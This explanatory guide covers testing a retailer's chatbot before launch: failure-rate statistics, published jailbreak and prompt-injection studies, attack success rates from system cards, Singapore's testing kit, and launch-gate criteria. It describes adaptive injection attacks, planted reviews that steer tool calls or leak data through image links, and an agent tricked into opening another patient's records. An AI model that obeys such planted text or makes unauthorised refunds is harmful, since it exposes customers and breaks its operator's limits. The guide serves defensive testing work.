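A launch team can settle some questions about a chatbot by reading its code, such as whether the retailer's refund code checks that the customer in the session owns the order. The model's replies are harder to judge, because the same question can get a correct answer in one conversation and a false promise in the next. The team can only estimate how often that happens. How much testing it needs depends on the failure rate it will accept, and on whether it is preparing for customers or attackers.

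### What inspection can settle

| Failure condition | What the team can inspect | What it has to measure or try out |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing the system prompt | Whether the prompt or tool descriptions contain a key, personal data or an access rule | Nothing, if they contain none of these |
| Exposing another user's data | Whether the code checks the owner on every route to a record | Whether data gets mixed up under heavy load |
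| Being steered out of scope | The limits on each tool | How often the chatbot makes false promises or gives harmful answers |
| Calling tools without identity checks | The check, and what it accepts as proof of identity | Whether each tool refuses another customer's request |
| Lacking rate limits | The caps, and the switch for each tool | Whether a burst of requests gets past a cap |
| Lacking logs | The fields in each entry | Whether an investigator can reconstruct an attack |

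If the order service rejects a request that carries the wrong customer's session, it will normally reject it again, so the team doesn't have to send it 300 times. But the team needs to try every tool and every route to a record, and find out what each check accepts as proof of identity, since ServiceNow's check accepted an email address.

### The rule of three

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If a chatbot makes a false promise in one out of ten conversations, a team that runs only one test conversation has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

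A larger sample allows a more useful statement. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the team holds n independent conversations. All of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can then ask how high p could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

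After 300 conversations without a failure, the bound is 1%. If about 50,000 of the retailer's conversations each month are of the kind tested, such as questions about returns, a rate of 1% would mean 500 false answers a month. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. The team would need 30,000 conversations without a failure to lower the bound to five false answers a month.

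One failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, or roughly 800 conversations a month. The team should report that figure rather than fix the one answer and report no failures.

The rule holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of one another. The retailer can draw its questions at random from old support emails, after removing personal details. If it asks 30 questions ten times each, it learns how much the model's answers vary but tests only 30 wordings. If failures depend mostly on how customers phrase things, the bound from those 300 conversations is closer to 10% than to 1%.

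Repeating the whole test until it comes out clean also breaks the rule. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure, so a team that runs the test 14 times has about a 50% chance of at least one clean run. The team should count the earlier runs too. After a fix, it needs new questions, because the developers may have repaired only the answers they saw fail.

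### Attackers choose their inputs

The rule of three describes an average over ordinary questions, not the questions an attacker would choose. Suppose one question in 10,000 uses a wording that always makes the chatbot promise an undeserved refund. A random sample of 300 questions has a 3% chance of including that wording, and customers would use it by accident about five times a month. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, and so can anyone who reads about it online.

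Testing with a fixed list of known attacks isn't enough to show that a chatbot passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

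They did this with attacks that adapt. In one method, a program tries several attack texts, scores how close each came to its goal, and has a language model write variations on the best ones. In another, the attacking model learns from its scores. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Two of the defences try to keep the model on its task, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Attacks from a standard list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks found by the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that look for injected text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth 71%. Many of these attacks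 presented the malicious step as a routine company procedure, so a filter could hardly block them without also blocking real procedures.

People did even better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

A shop should expect lower rates than these from its visitors. Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. The search against the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, while a website visitor sees only the reply. But the gap between 1% and 95% for the same defence shows that a low score on a fixed list is weak evidence of safety.

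### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 invented workplaces, including customer support, finance and healthcare. Each agent had simulated tools and a written policy. The organisers hid which model was behind each agent. They told attackers immediately whether they had succeeded, so they could revise their attempts.

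The attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them got a model to break a policy. Every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. A team that tests only by typing into the chat window will therefore miss the kind of attack that succeeds more often.

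In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical AI assistant to open another patient's records. The policy forbade this, but nothing in the simulated software stopped it. An identity check could have blocked the request regardless of what the model did.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Models broke 20% to 60% of the policies after one attack per task, and most broke nearly all of them after ten. Attacks that had worked against the most resistant models tended to work against the others too. Attackers and launch teams can therefore both save a lot of effort by collecting attacks that have worked elsewhere.

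Later models resist these attacks much better. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 and found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a personal summary of Anthropic's results, reports a success rate of 0.1% with one try on the contest's own attacks and still near zero with 100. TechFeed, a Japanese news service, reports that Anthropic has since replaced that test because its models almost always passed.

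The improvement is too large to dismiss. However, testing a model against attacks from spring 2025 doesn't measure how well it resists newer ones, and the replacement test immediately produced failures again.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish such results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the replacement test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while coding, using tools or operating a screen.

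| Model | Setting and safeguards | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Replacement test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Replacement test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Replacement test | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Replacement test | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, direct attacks | Average over attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
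| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, without safeguards | Average over attempts | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | Average over attempts | 0.5% |

The first four rows come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the next two from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the last two from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model, and a company that rents the model should find out whether it gets them too.

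Anthropic helped design the test on which its own models came first, so other developers may reasonably want a separate check. OpenAI's figures don't provide one, because its tests use different attacks and settings. The results also rank OpenAI's own models differently. Sol was the most resistant version of GPT-5.6 on Anthropic's test but the least resistant of three on OpenAI's indirect attacks, behind Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%.

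Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But people wrote the scenarios to cover the attacks they could think of, so the sample isn't random.

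None of these figures applies to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026. A company that uses either should look up the results for that exact model, not its predecessor, along with the number of tries and the safeguards in place. Even a result with no failures would still leave doubt. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI now warns that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

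### Why a model's score does not transfer to an application

A system card describes how a model behaves in the developer's test environment, but customers use the model with the company's own instructions, documents and tools. A model's behavior can differ greatly between environments. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

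The system prompt also matters. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on the Claude website than with no system prompt. A retailer that pays to use the model starts without those instructions.

A good score can be meaningless if the company's own software accepts forged chatbot replies, as several website plugins did. Testing the model alone would not reveal that flaw.

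Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops tools for testing AI, matched 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) points out that most testing concentrates on the model, although connecting it to existing data and systems adds places where something can fail. One of the applications was a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages for WhatsApp users. Its testers used public collections of attacks for a first impression, but needed 386 prompts of their own to look for weaknesses specific to that service.

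A low score in a system card is a good reason to choose one model over another, and a high score is a good reason to avoid a model, but the company still needs to run its own tests.

### A test plan for the retailer

The sample sizes below are illustrative. The team should test the complete chatbot, with its real system prompt, help pages and filters, but connect it to invented customers and to tools that make no real payments.

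| Test | Sample | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal requests | 300 real questions, each in a new conversation | A wrong promise, or a refusal to help |
| Ordinary out-of-scope requests | 300 plain questions about medicines, special discounts and the like | A harmful answer, or a promise that a customer would believe |
| Direct injection | 200 known attacks, then two people for two days each | An action or disclosure that the shop forbids |
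| Indirect injection | Several planted texts in every source the chatbot reads, with 20 innocent questions for each | The chatbot follows the planted text |
| Long conversations | 50 conversations of 30 messages | A rule that held at the start no longer holds |
| Other languages | The most serious tests again, in each language that customers use | A failure that did not occur in English |
| Every tool | Requests with missing, ambiguous and false details | A call with the wrong order, amount or address |
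| Innocent requests that resemble attacks | 100 messages | The chatbot or a filter blocks them |

The team should set its pass marks before testing starts, since it can easily find reasons to accept a result it has already seen. For the first two rows, it can use the rule of three. For the attacks, a percentage means little because it depends on which attacks the testers chose. It is more useful to report how many tries and hours the first success took, and what the attacker then reached. If two skilled people fail for two days, the shop knows that its defences can withstand at least that much effort from those two.

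The testers attacking the chatbot should know how its defences work. Some real attackers will work this out or hear it from a former employee, and the team would learn little from two days spent guessing at a filter's rules. The testers should also spend some of their time on forged messages, which nobody can send from the chat window.

In an indirect test, the chatbot will appear to resist the planted review if the search never retrieves it. Before recording a pass, the tester should check the log to confirm that the review's text reached the model.

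Long conversations need their own test because an attacker can begin with harmless requests and escalate slowly, and because the developer's instructions may be many thousands of tokens back by the end. Half of the 50 conversations can be gradual attacks, and the rest can be long and confused, with a customer who changes her mind about which of four parcels she means.

The last row tests whether the chatbot refuses harmless messages. "Ignore my last message, I've found the parcel" looks like an injection but is innocent. A customer may also write in anger, or ask whether a cleaning product is poisonous to cats. A shop can always reduce successful attacks by making the filter stricter, and a chatbot that refused everything would pass every attack test in the plan. Without this row, the results would show the benefit of a stricter filter but not how many harmless messages it blocks.

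Running the test conversations costs little. At 9 cents each, 300 conversations cost $27 and 30,000 cost $2,700. The main expense is deciding whether each answer was right.

### Singapore's starter kit

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes the most detailed public guidance on such tests. Its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. A company first chooses the relevant risks and sets its thresholds. It tests the whole application, then separate parts, such as the search or the filters, to find the causes of failures and any faults the earlier tests missed.

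Much of the kit's advice matches the retailer's plan. The kit recommends testing with direct attacks and with indirect ones, which plant text in the sources the application reads. It also recommends including a sample of legitimate requests to check whether the chatbot refuses too often. It advises testing across languages because protections against leaking confidential information could pass in English and fail in Chinese at a manufacturing company whose chatbot answered employees' questions in both.

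The kit sets no universal pass mark. Some harms, such as illegal content, call for zero unsafe responses on known test cases. For others, a company can compare the chatbot with human staff, a similar product or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% of responses to its 1,600 prompts to be safe, which would allow 80 unsafe ones. But a single serious failure, such as harmful specialist advice, still requires investigation. Using both rules is sensible because an average can hide a serious failure.

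IMDA suggests testing at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6% with 50 prompts and 1.5% with 200. Samples this small can catch a fault that affects one customer in ten but will probably miss one that affects one in a thousand.

A footnote also understates how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, which is where the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts, (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, falls to 0.0001. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%.

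Companies can enlarge a sample by having a model write variations. In one of the kit's case studies, a testing firm turned 68 questions about sensitive subjects into 680 adversarial prompts. This tests more wordings with little effort, but the variations aren't independent. If the chatbot had passed all 680, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been between 0.4%, the bound for 680 unrelated prompts, and 4.4%, the bound for 68.

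The kit differs most from the retailer's plan in its coverage of everything outside the model's replies. It is meant to supplement ordinary software and security testing, and the "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) that it recommends covers only attempts to produce bad content. It mentions access control in document search and checks on tool calls, but has no separate tests for a refund tool's identity check, spending caps or the audit log. A chatbot could therefore do well on all five risks and still give customers refunds on strangers' orders. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists a separate Singaporean framework for agents, updated in May 2026, which a company whose chatbot uses tools should also read.

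The risk from leaks and adversarial prompts depends on whose data a chatbot can reach and whose text it reads. Asana's connector was for employees, and the attack on Atlassian's began with a support ticket from outside. The kit's suggestion that these risks could matter less for an internal medical chatbot, because outsiders can't use it, therefore deserves some caution.

Parts of this guidance may become an international standard. In April 2026, the government agency Enterprise Singapore announced that Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI that builds on the kit.

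### Errors of automated graders

Testers rarely want to read 30,000 conversations, so they often have another language model grade the replies. IMDA warns that such graders can give different verdicts on the same reply, score longer answers higher and have the same weaknesses they are testing for. The attack being tested can also manipulate the grader. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders so easy to manipulate that they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

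A grader that misses failures weakens a clean result. If it catches a share s of the real failures, it will record failures at a rate of only p × s. The rule of three then limits p × s, so the bound on the true rate becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

With 300 clean conversations and a grader that catches 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.7% instead of 1%. At that rate, the retailer's chatbot could give more than 800 false answers a month.

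False alarms can make a chatbot look less safe than it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are real failures, and the grader catches eight of them but also flags 2% of the good replies. It reports about 28 failures, of which about 20 are good replies. A team that acts on this number without reading the flagged replies may tighten its filters unnecessarily.

The team can test the grader before relying on it by mixing in 30 replies that people have already judged to be failures, including polite and well-written ones. If the grader catches all 30, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 10% for failures of that kind. During the real test, a person should read every reply the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

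The team should check the chatbot's actions against the test system's order and payment records rather than ask a grader. A chatbot can write that it has refunded £38 when it hasn't, or apologise that it can't help after it has already changed the address. A simple program can compare the records with what should have happened. It can also search for canary records, which have unique codes, so a match needs no interpretation.

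### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies to the version that the team tested.

| What changes | What the retailer repeats |
|---|---|
| The model, including a new version of the same model | Every test of replies and tool calls, with new attacks by people |
| The system prompt or a tool description | All fixed sets of questions and attacks, including the innocent requests |
| The help pages | Questions about the changed pages |
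| A new source of documents | Access tests, and indirect injection if strangers can write to it |
| A new tool, or a new field in an old one | Identity tests, and all injection tests |
| A filter | Attacks and innocent requests |
| Nothing that the company knows of | A small sample on a regular schedule |

A more capable model can have a new weakness, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with planted reviews in the plugin study. Providers also update models without changing the name customers use to request them. The retailer should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and otherwise run a sample of its tests every day.

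Changing the system prompt takes only a minute, but IMDA warns that an edit that fixes one kind of failure may cause another. For example, if the retailer adds an instruction not to discuss compensation, the chatbot may stop telling customers how to return a broken kettle.

When a chatbot gets a new tool, the team has to repeat the injection tests that the chatbot has already passed, even if the model and the reviews it reads haven't changed. For example, once the chatbot can change addresses, an instruction in a review could make it change one. Before, the same instruction could only have caused a bad answer.

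To check whether a change made the chatbot worse, the team should put the same questions to the old and new versions and look at those whose result changed. Suppose 12 questions that used to pass now fail, and two that used to fail now pass. If the change had made no difference, a split at least that bad would occur less than 1% of the time. Comparing the total number of failures would show this less clearly, because most questions give the same result both times. The team can reuse old questions for this comparison, but it needs a new sample to set a new upper bound on the failure rate. It can draw that sample from customer conversations since the last test, which will include questions that nobody at the shop thought of.

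## How do the findings combine into a decision to launch, narrow or delay?

Testing gives the retailer different kinds of results, such as a count of successful attacks, a missing check in the refund code and a log with gaps. Its managers must then decide whether to launch the chatbot as built, launch it with fewer functions or delay it. They should decide whether to launch each function based on its worst defect, because good results elsewhere don't repair that defect. An overall score would be a poor basis for the decision because it can hide a serious defect. A chatbot that avoids five of the six failure conditions would score 83%, but it might still pay one customer's refund to another.

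### Six conditions and three kinds of chatbot

How serious a defect is depends mostly on what the chatbot can access. In the table, a blocker stops the launch of the affected function, and a conditional defect stops it only in the circumstances given.

| Failure condition | Public information only | Access to a user's private data | Power to change records or move money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals its system prompt | Conditional: blocks if the prompt contains a working key or personal data | Conditional: also blocks if an access rule in the prompt works only while secret | Conditional: same test, but leaked tool descriptions give attackers more to aim at |
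| Exposes another user's data | Blocker: visitors type personal details even into a help chatbot | Blocker: the company can't take back what a stranger has read | Blocker: the stranger might also use the details to pose as the customer |
| Simple prompts steer it out of scope | Conditional: blocks if plain questions produce harmful answers or believable false promises | Conditional: also blocks if a stranger's text can make it send private data out | Conditional: also blocks if any attack causes an unauthorised action and no code caps the loss |
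| Calls tools without identity checks | Fix later: opening hours are the same for everyone | Blocker: a mistyped order number could show a stranger's order | Blocker: one customer could collect another's refund |
| Lacks rate limits | Conditional: blocks if there is no spending cap | Conditional: also blocks if nothing caps the number of lookups | Blocker: nobody can say how much a trick could cost |
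| Lacks logs | Conditional: a record of questions, retrieved passages and replies is enough | Blocker: nobody could tell whom a leak affected | Blocker: nobody could tell why the chatbot paid |

The retailer's chatbot answers questions from help pages, looks up orders and pays refunds, so it belongs in all three columns, and the team should apply the table to each function separately. If the server rejects every refund and change of address, the rest of the chatbot only has to meet the standard in the middle column.

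### When one weakness makes another worse

A leaked tool description matters more when the tool lacks an identity check. Suppose an attacker learns that the refund tool has fields for a customer number, an order number and an amount. He has learned nothing useful if the server ignores the model's customer number and uses the one from the session, but if the tool trusts the model's number, he knows which details to include in a false request. The shop should fix the tool rather than hide the description, since an attacker could also guess the fields.

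Functions that pass their tests separately can still be unsafe together. The retailer might add product reviews, order lookup and pictures in replies to the chatbot in separate updates. Together, these give it what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out. A planted review could then make the model put a customer's address into an image link that sends it to an attacker. A team that tested each change alone might miss this, so whoever approves a launch should also see a list of everything the chatbot can read and every place it can send text.

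Missing logs make other weaknesses more expensive because they delay discovery. A rough estimate of the loss from a fault is:

loss = incidents per day × cost of each × days until someone stops it

If people use a £50 refund trick ten times a day, the shop loses £500 if staff stop it after one day and £15,000 if they stop it after 30. A daily cap on refunds only partly makes up for slow detection, because with a cap of £1,000 a day, the shop could still lose £30,000 in those 30 days.

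Safeguards can also be weaker in combination than they look. Suppose the model resists 99% of attacks and a filter, tested separately, catches 90%. If the two failed independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get through. But an attacker can search for wording that beats both, so the team should test them together.

### The retailer's verdict

The invented results below are for the complete chatbot. Suppose the order lookup and address tools already take the customer's number from the session, but the refund tool, which another developer built, does not.

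| Result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers recovered the system prompt in 9 of 10 tries, and it contains no secrets | Doesn't block | Publishing it would expose nobody's data and bypass no access rule |
| No canary record leaked in 400 tries | Pass, with a code review | The tries alone can't rule out a rare leak |
| The refund tool trusts a customer number supplied by the model | Blocks refunds | The model can name any customer |
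| 3 of 300 attacks produced a refund | Repeat after fixing the tool | All three refunds were on strangers' orders |
| Logs hold only users' messages and the chatbot's replies | Blocks every function that reads private data or changes anything | Nobody can see what the model read or requested |
| The server allows 60 requests a minute and has no spending cap | Blocks every public release | The shop hasn't set a limit on its bill |

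The team had already assumed that outsiders would read the prompt, so a recovery rate of ten in ten would have led to the same verdict as nine in ten.

Even after 400 clean tries, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three, or nearly 40 conversations a day in a shop that has 5,000. If the team divided the tries equally among five routes to the data, the upper bound for each route is 3.75%. The retailer can accept the result only if reviewers have also read the code and found a working ownership check on every route.

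The refund tool's defect caused the three refunds, so they don't count as a separate blocker. The test payment system shows that each refund was on another customer's order, which the chat logs can't establish. If the attackers had obtained refunds on their own orders, the shop would have needed to cap the loss instead.

A 1% success rate also understates the danger. At 60 requests a minute, an attacker could try all 300 attacks in five minutes. If one always worked, he could then repeat it to collect 60 refunds a minute, worth £3,000 even if the tool enforced the £50 limit.

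The full chatbot therefore can't launch until the retailer fixes the refund tool and the logs and adds a spending cap. The retailer can make all three changes in ordinary code, without waiting for a better model, and can launch parts of the chatbot as it completes them.

| Release | What customers can do | What the retailer must finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Ask about deliveries, returns and opening hours | Add a spending cap, log the retrieved passages and make the server reject every tool call |
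| Orders | Also look up their own orders | Log the model's full input, the tool calls and the account, cap lookups and pass the reconstruction drill |
| Addresses | Also change where a parcel goes | Add a confirmation page that shows the old and new addresses, and cap the number of changes |
| Refunds | Also claim up to £50 | Take the customer number from the session, enforce the £50 limit and a daily total in code, and attack the new version |

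Even before the help release, the retailer still needs to measure how often the chatbot makes false promises when customers ask ordinary questions. Replaying the 300 old attacks isn't enough to test the repaired refund tool. Those attacks relied on naming a stranger, so the testers need new ones that seek undeserved refunds on the attacker's own orders.

### What official guidance requires before deployment

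A retailer that wants an outside standard in Europe can start with *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by the European standards organisation ETSI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard sets duties for developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and for system operators, who deploy one. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model would normally be both.

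The standard requires ("shall") operators to test a system before deploying it and recommends ("should") that they use independent security testers. Most of the six failure conditions have some counterpart in the standard.

| Failure condition | Closest provision in the standard | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals its system prompt | Check that outputs don't let users work out non-public aspects of the model | Should |
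| Exposes another user's data | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access | Shall |
| Simple prompts steer it out of scope | Design the system to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | Shall |
| Calls tools without identity checks | Grant only the permissions that the system needs, and assess their risk | Shall |
| Lacks rate limits | Control attacks through an interface offered to outside customers or partners, for example with rate limits | Shall, but the limits are only an example |
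| Lacks logs | Log system and user actions to support investigations | Shall |

The retailer's logs would probably fail this standard because they omit what the system did. It is less clear whether the refund tool would fail. A chatbot that serves every customer arguably needs permission to refund every order, so a company could claim to meet the provision on permissions without checking that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. The standard also requires a review of access controls, which ought to catch this defect, but it doesn't mention the defect specifically or require a spending cap.

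The standard also contains no pass mark. Operators must choose controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance", and according to the text, some extra risk will remain in AI systems whatever the controls. One company could therefore accept a result of 3 successful attacks in 300 while another rejects it.

The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has nearly identical provisions and no pass mark either. The code is voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions bind only organisations that choose to follow it. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the example of a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The guide does not cover how to verify that a company has met each provision, because standards bodies have a separate process for that.

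NIST's recent material also leaves the company to set the threshold. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, adds considerations about AI to NIST's existing voluntary framework for managing security risks, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's ten principles for agent identity are more relevant to the retailer's problem. Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but reports that companies apply the principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, data and tools.

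In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for controlling highly capable agents. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test such agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices' central term, "control incident", excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker has instructed the agent. A refund that a customer tricked the retailer's chatbot into paying would therefore not count as a control incident. The practices do require senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a deployment starts.

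Official bodies can write pass/fail criteria when the subject is narrow enough. Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk* describes a specification with test scenarios and pass/fail criteria for safeguards against deepfakes. A single attack success rate for all chatbots would make little sense, because the same rate is harmless in a help chatbot and expensive in one that pays refunds. But a standard could still require that a tool always reject another customer's order number.

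A company can also pay for an outside assessment, but should check what it covers. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the British Standards Institution now tests finished chatbots, including the company's own data, prompts and filters. The listed measures include correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, but not access control or logs, so good results would not show that the retailer's refund tool is safe to launch.

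### Objections to a strict gate

Checklists can replace judgment. A reviewer at an organisation that used ServiceNow's software could have ticked the boxes for an identity check and human approval, and an outsider could still have become an administrator. The team can reduce this risk by requiring a test result instead of a tick. It is much harder to write "We sent the refund service another customer's order number and it refused" without running the test than to write "identity check: yes". Someone should also have time to attack the system without following a checklist.

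The objection is partly right. The table covers six conditions, while OWASP's list also includes compromised components from suppliers and poisoned data, so a chatbot could pass every row and still have a serious defect that the table omits. But a written rule also protects judgment from pressure to launch. On the evening before an advertised launch, a tester will find it easier to point to a rule that managers accepted a month earlier than to argue that a defect feels dangerous.

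Strict gates can also push staff to unapproved tools. If the retailer delays its internal assistant for six months, an employee with 80 complaints to answer may paste them into a personal chatbot account. The retailer then has no log, no control over access and perhaps no contract that protects the customers' data, so the delay may not reduce the total risk. This is a good reason to quickly release an assistant that drafts letters without access to customer records, but not to launch one that shows staff other departments' files, because that would add a leak without ensuring that anyone stopped using a personal account.

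Delay costs the retailer money and makes customers wait longer on the telephone. A deaf customer may not be able to call at all. Suppose the retailer expects the full chatbot to save £2,000 a day in staff time, of which £1,200 comes from general questions. Delaying the whole chatbot for four weeks would cost £56,000. Launching the help release on time and delaying only the rest would cost £22,400. At £3,000 a minute, the refund attack could cost more than that in eight minutes.

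The harm from delaying a launch matters least when the problem is easy to fix. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* reports that the NCSC has urged software makers to eliminate "unforgivable vulnerabilities", which have cheap, well-documented fixes. A refund tool that doesn't check the session and a missing spending cap both fit that description. False promises are harder to fix, because developers may work for months to reduce them without eliminating them. Managers then have to compare the harm from the remaining false promises with the harm from waiting, and reasonable people may disagree about how many are acceptable.

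### Learning from a staged release

A staged release produces evidence that laboratory tests can't, since real customers ask questions that testers wouldn't think of. The retailer could open the help release to 1% of its visitors for a week, then to 10%, and then to everyone. It should choose the visitors at random, because volunteers tend to be more patient and more comfortable with technology.

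At 5,000 conversations a day, 1% of the traffic gives 350 conversations in a week. If someone checks them all and finds no false promise, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.9%. At 10% of the traffic, the same result across a week's 3,500 conversations lowers the bound to about 0.09%. Only checked conversations count, so a week without complaints is much weaker evidence. The shop should decide in advance which results allow the next stage and which send the chatbot back.

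A small release is no substitute for fixing blockers. If 1% of visitors use a chatbot that leaks addresses, fewer people are harmed, but a stranger can still read a customer's address. Early stages can also look safer than the full launch will be. Fraudsters have little reason to study a chatbot that almost nobody can open, and a caching fault that appears under heavy load may not show up until the last stage. The daily caps should therefore stay in place after the chatbot opens to everyone.

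### Who may accept the remaining risk

The decision to accept the remaining risk should be made by a senior manager who will answer for the harm and has the authority to stop the service. This might be the finance director for refunds and, for customers' data, the executive responsible for privacy, with advice from the company's data protection officer. The project manager should not make the decision, since she has promised a launch date.

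A manager can accept losses only on behalf of the company. The finance director may decide that happier customers are worth £500 a day in undeserved refunds, because the company pays for them. But she can't agree on a customer's behalf to let a stranger read that customer's address. No one, however senior, should therefore approve an exception for cross-user leaks or missing identity checks.

Other defects can receive one, if the company writes it down. An exception has to name the defect, who could lose by it, the largest possible loss, the temporary safeguard, the person responsible for the fix and a date on which permission ends. Suppose the retailer has repaired its refund tool, and new attacks show that customers can still talk the chatbot into refunds on parcels that arrived on time:

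```
Defect:         2 of 300 attacks won a refund on the attacker's own order
Who loses:      The shop only
Largest loss:   £500 a day, enforced by the refund service
Safeguard:      Staff compare refunds with delivery records each morning
Fix:            Refund tool checks the carrier's record before paying
Responsible:    Head of payments
Ends:           31 January 2027
Ends early if:  Refunds reach the daily limit two days in a row
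Accepted by:    Finance director, 1 December 2026
```

The refund service should stop paying on 31 January unless someone has finished the fix or signed a new exception. Otherwise, people will forget the date and the temporary permission will become permanent. The customer service team should also have a copy, so they recognise the problem when it appears.

### When to withdraw a running chatbot

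The reasons for blocking a launch apply equally after launch. The retailer should list them in advance so that an employee on a night shift can act without first debating how serious a finding is.

| What the shop discovers | What it switches off |
|---|---|
| One customer's data has reached another | The function that leaked it, or the whole chatbot until staff know which one did |
| The chatbot has changed or refunded a stranger's order | The tool it used |
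| A working key appears in a reply | The key, which staff replace at once, and any function that relied on it until they have done so |
| Ordinary questions produce dangerous advice | The subject, or the whole chatbot if staff can't isolate the subject |
| The log has stopped, or its refunds don't match the payment system's | Every tool that reads private data or changes anything |
| The provider has changed the model without notice | Functions that depend on the model's judgment, until a sample of the tests passes |
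| Someone has published the system prompt, which contains no secrets | Nothing |

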